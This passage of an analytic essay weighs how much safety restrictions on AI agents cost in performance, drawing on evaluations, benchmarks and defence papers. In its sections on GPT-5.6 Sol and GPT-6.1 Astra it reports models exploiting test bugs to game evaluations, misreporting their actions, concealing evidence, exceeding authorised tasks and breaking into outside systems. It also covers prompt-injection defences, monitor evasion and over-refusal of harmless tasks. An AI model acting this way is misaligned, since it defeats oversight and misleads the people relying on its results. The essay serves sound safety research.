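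Monroe conceded that his design is less general than a human. He said the detector in effect turns a general system into a narrow one, and how narrow depends on how much unfamiliarity the operator will tolerate. This reduces performance. Suppose the detector refuses one maintenance job in ten, and an engineer spends two hours on each refused job, at a total cost of \$200. The average cost per job rises from \$30 to \$47, so the monthly budget of \$30,000 covers about 640 jobs instead of 1,000. The agent would attempt the unfamiliar jobs, and whether that is an advantage depends on how many it gets right.

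Unfamiliar situations are also hard to avoid because records of a system's past conversations can remain outside it, where it may find them later. Another commenter gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept no memory between conversations but could search the web. It found reports about the user who had revealed its code name, Sydney, and responded to him with hostility. The commenter added that designers want a model trained in 2023 to still work in 2025, when its search results will be unlike anything in its training.

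Monroe agreed that this was a problem and proposed dividing the work. A second AI, trained on structural simulations and cut off from the internet, would inspect the plans in case a hostile AI had designed the building to collapse. A third would construct the building and halt if the plans looked strange. The firm selling the inspections would risk bankruptcy if it approved a dangerous design. Monroe accepted that some builders would skip these precautions and that buildings would sometimes collapse.

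### Buyers who want something other than reliability

The same commenter doubted that every buyer puts reliability first. People use AI to make art and chat with it for entertainment, where an occasional strange result does little harm. They may also want a personal assistant that remembers them. Even so, the commenter was about 75 percent persuaded that commercial systems would keep avoiding accumulated state, partly because Microsoft had limited the length of Bing's conversations soon after its release.

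Monroe replied that even art has features a company can check. If a customer asks for a picture of a dog eating ice cream, the dog should not be eating meat, and once a company has got this right, it will not want the model to change. An assistant can use the readable file to remember its user.

That file is a sensible compromise that would remove much of the stateless design's disadvantage, but it would also bring back some of the risk. If the maintenance service writes down something false about a customer's code, every later job starts from the same mistake. Monroe was strict about this elsewhere, treating long passages of free text that a model writes during a job as accumulated state. By that standard, the agents of 2026 are not stateless, because they write out long chains of reasoning as they work. Their weights normally stay fixed in use, so companies have kept the part of his design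 that makes testing easier, but they have dropped much of the part that limits memory.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

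| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

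The evaluation supports Monroe only if an honest model would have done better, which we don't know. When the evaluators penalise the misbehaviour, the estimate falls to 11.3 hours, less than a twentieth of its highest value. An honest model might have solved the same tasks properly, or it might have failed them and also scored 11.3 hours. If it had failed them, cheating would not have lowered the score under strict marking and would have raised it greatly under lax marking.

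Most customers are less able to catch cheating than these evaluators, who looked for it and knew what counted as a legitimate solution. Someone who pays for code that passes a set of tests may accept code that passes by a trick. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software, but it looked excellent on ordinary benchmarks. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a broad index of intelligence, at about half the estimated cost. A buyer comparing those numbers would have had no reason to avoid it.

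### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking first.

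Misbehaviour certainly costs a company money when it stops the company from selling a model. This is the best recent example in favour of the performance claim, and the company based its decision on its own tests, much as Monroe would have wanted.

The details are less favourable to him. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that pushes harder finishes more work but also tries to use tools it shouldn't. On this evidence, the less safe model was more capable, and OpenAI cancelled its launch because it failed a separate safety standard. A developer with a lower standard could have sold it, and customers might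 not have discovered the problem quickly, since one of the model's faults was misreporting its own actions.

### Revenue in a year of incidents

The large AI developers' revenue grew very quickly despite repeated incidents of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company later disclosed further breaches. If unsafe behaviour made AI products worse in ways that buyers noticed, these incidents should have hurt sales.

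Anthropic's figures are the best sourced, because the company had to report them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that revenue rose from \$1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to \$16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US\$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about \$17 billion, up about 47 percent from the second quarter.

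OpenAI's figures are much weaker. Bloomberg's figure of \$10 billion for the third quarter, almost three times that of a year earlier, came from one unnamed person. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing \$70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. A later Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, put annualised revenue at \$50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. The Axios and Journal figures for late September can't both be right unless they measure different things. Bloomberg's \$10 billion a quarter is \$40 billion a year, which fits \$50 billion at the end of a fast-growing quarter better than \$70 billion. OpenAI's own measure combines subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use, so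 one busy month can raise it considerably.

OpenAI's revenue is more relevant here because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra are its models. Even the lower figures show strong growth through the summer, which rules out the idea that buyers abandon a developer at the first sign of untrustworthy behaviour. But we cannot tell from these figures how fast sales would have grown without the incidents. The reported incidents also came mainly from tests and training, so few customers were directly harmed.

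Buyers seem to react to quality they can see. The Hindustan Times text describes a surge in sales after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, and it attributes the later slowdown largely to a disappointing successor, GPT-6.2.

### Visible and hidden failures

A failure makes a product less competitive when customers or testers notice it and it harms someone who can reject the product. Developers then have a reason to fix it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built after the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in commercial use, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is one test, which OpenAI designed and ran itself, and GPT-6.1 Astra soon had trouble staying within its limits again, but the result still shows how much developers can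 reduce a failure once they know about it.

People have less chance to fix a failure that stays hidden in tests. Monroe's test jobs would catch sabotage only if the model could not tell them from real ones. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. OpenAI reported internal incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, and its measured failure rate will then be a poor guide to how often it fails in real jobs. A stateless pipeline gives the model fewer clues about whether it is being tested, but the job itself may contain some.

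The evaluators took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. They would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra makes that worry harder to dismiss. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model keeps to its authorised limits better than its predecessor, but that its written reasoning, which developers read for signs of trouble, is harder to monitor. The model may really have improved, but developers are now less able to check.

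Other failures are visible to someone, but the developer and the buyer do not pay for them. Such failures can persist while the product improves, as the maintenance service shows. In the case where the agent costs the company \$24 per job in computing and \$6 in mistakes, its total equals the restricted version's \$30. Suppose that one job in 10,000 also leaves a security hole that later costs the customer \$200,000, and that nobody traces it to the agent. This adds an average of \$20 per job in customer losses that do not appear in the company's accounts.

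The company now follows Monroe's recommendation by measuring the mistakes it can see and adding tests until it has removed nine tenths of them. The agent's cost to the company falls to \$24.60 per job, so the monthly budget buys about 1,220 jobs, compared with 1,000 from the restricted version. This gives the agent a clear lead in the market, but its most expensive fault remains, because customers still lose \$20 per job to security holes. Including that loss, the agent's true cost is \$44.60 per job, compared with \$30 for the restricted version if it leaves no such holes.

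## How to measure what a restriction costs

In the last example, the same agent cost \$24.60 or \$44.60 per job, depending on whose losses the accounts included. Measurements of the performance gap depend just as much on what the tester counts. In experiments since 2024, some restrictions have lowered a model's task success by more than 40 percentage points, while others have had no effect or even seemed to help. Some of this variation comes from differences between the restrictions, and some comes from uneven comparisons.

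### A fair comparison

A tester who wants to know what a restriction costs should follow four rules:

1. Run the same base model with and without the restriction, and change one restriction at a time.
2. Give both versions the same budget, counting wages as well as computing, and put equal effort into tuning them.
3. Include both short and long tasks.
4. Report success, cost, delay and the severity of failures separately.

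Let $S_U(B,n)$ and $S_R(B,n)$ be the shares of tasks of length $n$ that the unrestricted and restricted versions complete on a budget $B$. The performance gap is then

$$G(B,n) = S_U(B,n) - S_R(B,n),$$

and a negative value means that the restricted version is ahead.

Some researchers define the safety tax so that it can't be negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method of safety training for reasoning models, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from the same base model. This definition follows the first rule, but it counts any improvement as a tax of zero, so measurements based on it could never confirm Monroe's claim that restricted systems do better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes there is a loss before anyone has measured it.

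Journalists broke the first rule in September 2026 when they covered ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI must figure out by playing. A widely repeated comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 99.9 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can see and remember. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. On the harness used for Sol's score, Astra got 62.7 percent, so its lead was about 55 points instead of 92.

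Leaving out part of the spending can reverse a result. The restricted version of the software-maintenance service costs \$10 per job in computing, against \$24 for the agent, but the engineer's approval adds \$20 and makes it the more expensive of the two. A tester who counts only computing would wrongly conclude that the restricted version is much cheaper.

Because errors compound, a comparison that uses only short tasks can miss a large difference on long ones. The table shows this for two versions with slightly different success rates per step, again assuming that a single error makes the whole task fail.

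| Steps in the job | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 7.5 points |

The gap rises and then falls as jobs get longer, because both versions fail nearly all of the longest ones. A steadier measure is the length at which each version completes half its jobs, which is 69 steps for one and 138 for the other. METR's time horizons, which the previous section described, use the same idea.

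Delay is different from labour. An engineer may need only 12 minutes to approve a change, but if she checks the queue once a day, the customer may wait until the next day. A test of ordinary size can miss rare, severe failures. If one job in 10,000 leaves an expensive security hole, a test of 1,000 jobs has a 90 percent chance of including no such job. Testers have to search for these failures separately.

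### Fixed workflows

The best-known result in favour of a restricted design comes from *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024). The system it describes repairs software in a fixed order of steps, so the model never decides what to do next. The model first narrows the search from files to functions to particular lines. It then writes 40 candidate repairs, and the system runs tests on them and submits one.

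Xia and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from public Python projects, and compared it with the reported results of 26 agent-based systems. Several of these used the same model, GPT-4o, so the comparison with them is fairly even.

| System, all using GPT-4o | Type | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentatBot | Closed-source agent | 114 (38.0%) | Not reported |
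| Agentless | Fixed workflow | 96 (32.0%) | \$0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | Open-source agent | 92 (30.7%) | Not reported |
| Moatless | Open-source agent | 74 (24.7%) | \$0.14 |
| SWE-agent | Open-source agent | 55 (18.3%) | \$2.53 |

The fixed workflow, Agentless, solved 41 more problems than SWE-agent at little more than a quarter of the cost. It solved 22 more than Moatless but cost five times as much. Agentless cost about \$2.19 per solved problem and Moatless about \$0.57, so a customer with a small budget and many bugs might have preferred Moatless. MentatBot solved more problems than either, although outsiders could not check how. The performance gap between unrestricted agents and the fixed workflow on this benchmark therefore ranged from about −14 points with SWE-agent to +6 with MentatBot.

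Part of the workflow's lead also came from checks that an agent could use. When Xia and colleagues chose among the candidate repairs by majority vote alone, they solved 77 problems, about as many as Moatless. Running the project's existing tests raised the total to 81, and adding new tests that reproduced the reported bug raised it to 96.

Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on the models of the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem and often missed its own mistakes, and one wrong step could affect all the later ones. If that explanation is right, Agentless's advantage should disappear as models improve, and there is some evidence that it did. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a more carefully checked set of problems. The model scored 39 percent with Agentless and 61 percent with OpenAI's own software, which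 let it use tools and correct its work. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since OpenAI had built that software for its own models and did not match the costs. Still, within about seven months Agentless had gone from scoring higher than agents to scoring lower than this one.

### Limits on what outside data can trigger

Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and some of these contain hidden instructions meant for the agent. CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what such text can do. One model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the job. A second model, which cannot take actions, reads the outside data and supplies values to the program. The data can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a new action.

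In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models with and without this restriction. They used 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, and 97 office, banking and travel tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that handle untrusted data. In both sets, a coordinating agent passed parts of each task to specialised agents. The table gives success rates without attacks.

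| Model | Equipment tasks, without and with CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% and 82.1% | 86.6% and 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% and 67.0% | 69.1% and 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% and 64.3% | 78.4% and 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% and 55.4% | 76.3% and 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% and 20.5% | 27.8% and 13.4% |

The average loss was 21.6 points on the equipment tasks and about 23.5 on the others. More capable models tended to lose less, though not consistently. Fable 5 lost four times as many points as GPT-5.5 on the equipment tasks. It refused many harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they resembled attacks. If the refused tasks are left out, its score falls only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent.

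In return, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. A stricter version, which also controls the messages between agents, reduced it to zero but lowered the score on the equipment tasks by another 3.2 points. But none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so on this test the company using that model would give up 13 points for no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because other researchers have found stronger attacks that sometimes work on every frontier model they tried.

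Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds that it needs a second one, it can fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already allowed for it. The researchers also had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planning model could not see the outputs. They consider this a small, one-time job, but someone who skipped it would have measured a much larger gap and blamed the restriction for it.

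Planning ahead is harder when the agent operates an ordinary computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to this setting and tests it on OSWorld, a set of tasks in programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. With this design, frontier models kept at most 57 percent of their performance, although some small open-source models improved by up to 19 percent. These results count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, so a user who couldn't tell which attempt had worked would see lower performance.

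Other ways of limiting an agent can provide similar protection while hindering its work to very different degrees. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares several on the same 76 tasks.

| Defence | Success when nobody attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeat the user's request to the agent | 82.9% | 25.4% |
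| Classifier that detects hidden instructions | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Choose the tools for the job before it starts | 69.7% | 6.5% |

Both the classifier and the tool filter stopped most attacks. The classifier lowered success on ordinary tasks by 25 points, while the tool filter apparently didn't lower it at all. The agent with the filter scored slightly higher than the undefended agent, but the difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 10 points either way for each score. A tester would need about 2,100 tasks to narrow that margin to 2 points. Many published comparisons are therefore too small to show whether a modest gap exists.

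The order in which a builder adds restrictions can also make one look useless. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans before it reads any data, and reports that the agent completed 53 percent of AgentDojo tasks while only 0.4 percent of attacks on it succeeded. Adding limits on where information could flow reduced successful attacks to zero but cut task success to 29 percent. Planning first had already provided nearly all the protection, so the limits had few attacks left to prevent on this test. They might have been worth the drop in task success if the first restriction had been a different one.

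*Environment Steering* (2026) reports that limits on data flow raised task success on AgentDojo by 12.7 percent and reduced successful attacks by 23.7 percent, averaged across models. For Kimi K2.5, which was already close to perfect, the limits were too strict and blocked some safe actions. Attacks can distract an agent from its task, so a defence may raise task success simply by stopping them. A company under attack would benefit from that kind of gain, but it would disappear where nobody attacks.

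### Training on approved steps

Some restrictions apply while the model is learning. Reinforcement learning normally teaches a system to make choices that lead to reward later, even when people don't understand why those choices work. *MONA*, a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method that removes this long-range incentive.

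In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action at step $i$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards,

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the plus sign with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks:

$$r_i + r^A_i.$$

The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer judges their steps sensible in advance. The overseer must not wait to see how a plan turns out before approving its steps. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes, the misbehaviour the method was supposed to prevent came back.

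In the main experiment on MONA, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed. Ordinary training produced tests so simple that bad code could pass. MONA used the same feedback but did not reward the test-writing step for making the next step easier. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. All ten repetitions of each method used a small Gemini model, which the researchers had told to program badly to leave room for improvement. The size of the gain therefore doesn't transfer to a commercial product.

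Which training method scored higher in this experiment depended on whether the tester used the model's own tests or the better ones. In the second experiment, a model had to decide on loans without considering nationality. The data was invented so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned an indirect way to use nationality and scored higher than with MONA, which reached about the best score possible without it. A lender who measured only accuracy would record a performance gap, but all of it came from breaking the rule.

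MONA can also reduce legitimate performance. In 2016 AlphaGo played a winning move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Writing in January 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered limited enough to handle by monitoring.

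### Refusal training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This doesn't change the model's memory or tools, but it limits what the model will do with them. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this training affects models that reason at length before answering. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions. One version learned from short, fixed refusals (DirectRefusal), and another from examples with long reasoning before the refusal (SafeChain).

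| Version | Average accuracy on maths and science | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at these tests than it was before reasoning training. The refusals cut its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12 problems out of 30 to 4. A likely reason is that the examples taught it to think briefly about everything.

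The longer examples did less damage and gave less protection. The trade-off also varied by model. On another model, DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered the score on difficult science questions by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On a third, LIMO32B, it lowered the score by 8 points and made harmful answers slightly more common.

The training was crude compared with what large developers do, so the 31-point loss is better read as a warning about careless methods than as an estimate of the loss that teaching a model to refuse must cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists later attempts to reduce the loss, such as filtering the training examples more carefully or freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning. According to the 2025 survey of trustworthiness in reasoning, such methods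 help but still leave a slight loss.

Training on human preferences can also make a model more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT was better at doing what people asked, but it had mainly learned to follow instructions, so its success is little evidence of how much usefulness a model loses by refusing them. OpenAI also saw scores fall on some standard language tests and had to change the training to reduce the losses.

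### Output filters

A developer can leave the main model unchanged and have other models screen its work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used a written set of rules to train filters to block dangerous requests and answers. It estimated that the filters would increase computing by 23.7 percent, based on how much text they would have to read and produce for 1,000 exchanges sampled from ordinary Claude traffic. It put the increase in refusals at 0.38 percentage points.

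In the maintenance service, filters at that price would add \$2.37 to the restricted version's \$10 of computing and \$5.69 to the agent's \$24. A safeguard whose cost rises with the amount of computing is therefore more expensive for the agent, and putting it on both versions narrows the gap. This comparison leaves out any delay from screening and any refused jobs that an engineer must finish.

Anthropic's later version, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), uses little computing to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and uses a fortieth of the computing of a filter that examines every exchange fully. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that engineering can greatly reduce the computing a filter needs.

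Small refusal rates can matter more to agents than to chatbots. If a filter wrongly stops 0.38 percent of exchanges at random, a job with 100 exchanges has a 32 percent chance of at least one interruption. At 0.05 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. Real mistakes are likely to cluster around sensitive subjects, so a company that fixes security holes would probably see more of them than this calculation suggests, and one that formats invoices would see fewer.

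### Memory

The largest recent difference comes from what a model can retain while it works. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results from two harnesses. ARC Prize built the Standard harness to treat every company's models alike, and it lets a model carry forward visible notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own method, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The reasoning effort in the table sets how much reasoning the model does.

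| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, \$26,098 | 98.6%, \$17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, \$40,705 | 99.9%, \$18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, \$38,166 | 98.0%, \$21,298 |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort settings. When both versions run at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points, and the version with more memory costs about a third less. At equal spending, the restricted version would be even further behind.

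OpenAI had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and summarised its history. In the second setup, it also wrote a sixth as much text. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again before each move. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction.

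Neither harness is stateless, so these results do not directly measure how much Monroe's design would lower performance. His pipeline starts each job afresh. If a whole game counts as one job, the model could keep its reasoning until the game ends and discard it before the next, which might not lower its score on this test at all. If each move counts as a separate job, a strict pipeline would probably score below 62.7 percent, because it could not pass on notes between moves as the Standard harness does. The maintenance service makes a fresh call for each step, so the stricter reading is closer to its design.

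The comparison is more relevant to Monroe's compromise, a memory file that people can read. The Standard harness has something like that file, while the Provider Adapter keeps reasoning that outsiders cannot see. Requiring visible memory was associated with a loss of 36 points, although OpenAI's summarising method also contributed. A visible file can still be hard to understand. Astra wrote its notes in a private shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

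Some of the loss may come from how the models were trained. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning preserved, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation. If a company trained a model to work from readable notes instead, the gap might shrink. A gap of this size also doesn't last long in a fast-moving market. This restriction set OpenAI back by less than one generation of models, since Astra with visible notes scored far higher in September than Sol had with full memory in July. The two scores come from different sets of games, but Sol had done worse on the set that ARC Prize used for Astra, so the real difference is probably larger.

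Measuring the effect of restricting memory between jobs takes a different experiment. The maintenance company could take a customer's last 50 jobs in order and run them twice, once with notes from earlier jobs and once without. The two versions should do equally well on the first job. If the version with notes is doing better by the twentieth, the difference is the performance lost by working without them. The company should also plant a false note early in the series and count how many later jobs it spoils, since starting each job fresh avoids that risk.

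### Whether the gap grows with task length

The table lists the gap for each restriction. A positive number means the less restricted version did better. The table omits Scientist AI, a proposed system that would only predict and explain, because its disadvantages are mostly unmeasured.

| Restriction | Task and model | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow (Agentless) | Software repair, GPT-4o, against SWE-agent | −13.7 points | 2024 |
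| Fixed workflow (Agentless) | Software repair, o3-mini | +22 points | January 2025 |
| Plan before reading data (CaMeL) | Equipment management, five models | +21.6 points on average, +5.4 for GPT-5.5 | October 2026 |
| Plan before reading data (adapted CaMeL) | Using a computer, frontier models | Loss of at least 43% of performance | 2026 |
| Choose tools in advance | 76 agent tasks | −2.6 points, within the margin of error | 2026 |
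| Reward only approved steps (MONA) | Small programming problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Positive on measured reward, negative on better tests | January 2025 |
| Refusal training | Maths and science, s1.1-32B | +7.1 or +30.9 points | March 2025 |
| Output filters | Ordinary Claude traffic | 23.7% more computing, 0.38 points more refusals | January 2025 |
| Visible notes only | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | +25 points | July 2026 |
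| Visible notes only | ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | +35.9 points | September 2026 |

None of these experiments varied only the length of the task, but for two of the restrictions the gap probably does grow with length. One is planning in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that a CaMeL plan for an AgentDojo task contained about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while their plans for using a computer contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. GPT-5.5 kept about 85 percent of its performance under CaMeL on the AgentDojo tasks, while frontier models kept at most 57 percent on the computer tasks. The models and the kind of work also differed, so length can't explain the whole drop, but a longer task does give a planner more events to foresee.

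The other is limited memory. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July began to discard old moves only after the history passed 175,000 characters, so that part of the restriction could not affect a short game. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it kept its reasoning. The later levels may simply be harder, but they also depend on what a player learned in the earlier ones.

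There is no comparable evidence for refusal training or tool filters. A tool filter might become more useful in long jobs, because the agent has more chances to use a tool it shouldn't. It might also become more harmful, if the job needs a tool that nobody expected.

Better models seem to lose less by planning in advance, but customers also give them longer jobs. A company that measures this loss on this year's typical job may therefore have the wrong figure by next year. It would learn more by testing each new model on the longest jobs it expects to sell, and testing again when the work changes.

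## Whether Scientist AI could match systems that act on their own

Most of the experiments so far took an ordinary model and restricted it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and deep learning pioneer, wants to build a different kind of model from scratch, which he calls Scientist AI. He claims it could be much safer than present systems without being less capable. If he is right, builders would have little reason to prefer an unrestricted system, and the objection would be much weaker.

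### How the design works

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. They want Scientist AI to keep only the intelligence. A world model generates causal theories that could explain its data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If $D$ is the data, $x$ a proposed action, $y$ a possible result and $T$ a theory, the ideal answer is

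$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T).$$

A theory gets more weight if it is simple and explains the data well. Suppose the software-maintenance company asks whether an update will crash a customer's server. One theory, with a probability of 80 percent, implies a 1 percent chance of a crash, and another, with a probability of 20 percent, implies a 30 percent chance. Weighting each prediction by its theory's probability gives an answer of 6.8 percent, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would report 1 percent.

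Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this network the Predictor. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the data, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

The training data would separate "X is true" from "someone wrote X". *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) gives the example of a job candidate who tells the interviewer "I agree with you", perhaps only to get the job. The data would record that the candidate said it, which is certainly true, and the model would have to estimate whether the candidate meant it. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

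Most questions about people and politics have few facts of that kind. So whenever the data records that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Bengio expects this to teach the model to answer questions about the world instead of repeating what a person would say.

Finally, the model's training should not depend on the effects of its predictions. Developers should score it only on how well it explains a fixed collection of past data. They should not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after they released its answers. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could increase its reward by making the world easier to predict, or by persuading people to give it more computers.

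### Four claims about competitiveness

Bengio and colleagues claim at the end of their 2025 paper that more data and computing power would improve both performance and safety. They reason that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and that more computing brings the network closer to it. But this argument concerns the limit of unlimited data and computing, and the 2026 paper leaves corrections for finite amounts outside its scope. The claim also compares a large Scientist AI with a smaller one. Agents improve with more computing too, so the claim doesn't establish which design would perform better with the same computing power.

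In an April 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said developers could reuse the network designs, training techniques and raw data behind present models and change only the training objective and the way they process the data. This is plausible, because the new objective resembles the prediction training that developers already do. However, the 2026 paper states requirements for the data processing without supplying a finished method. To get the mathematical guarantees, a company would also have to train a model from scratch rather than convert one it already owned.

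He did not expect the cost to be significantly different. That is a reasonable expectation for training if the techniques carry over, but answering questions could still cost more. The Predictor can reply directly or average over several sampled explanations, and using 20 explanations might take about 20 times as much computing as a direct reply. Current models also use a lot of computing to reason before they answer, so the difference could be small. Bengio estimated that the first full-scale model would cost billions of dollars. At the time, LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop the design, had raised about \$35 million from philanthropy.

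His boldest claim is that Scientist AI might be more capable. Its reasoning would consist of separate statements that the Predictor scores and that must be consistent with each other, while current models can write a plausible argument that doesn't support their answer. A model that learns causes should also handle unfamiliar situations better, since causal laws stay the same when circumstances change. These arguments are reasonable grounds for running the experiment, but they don't measure how capable Scientist AI would be.

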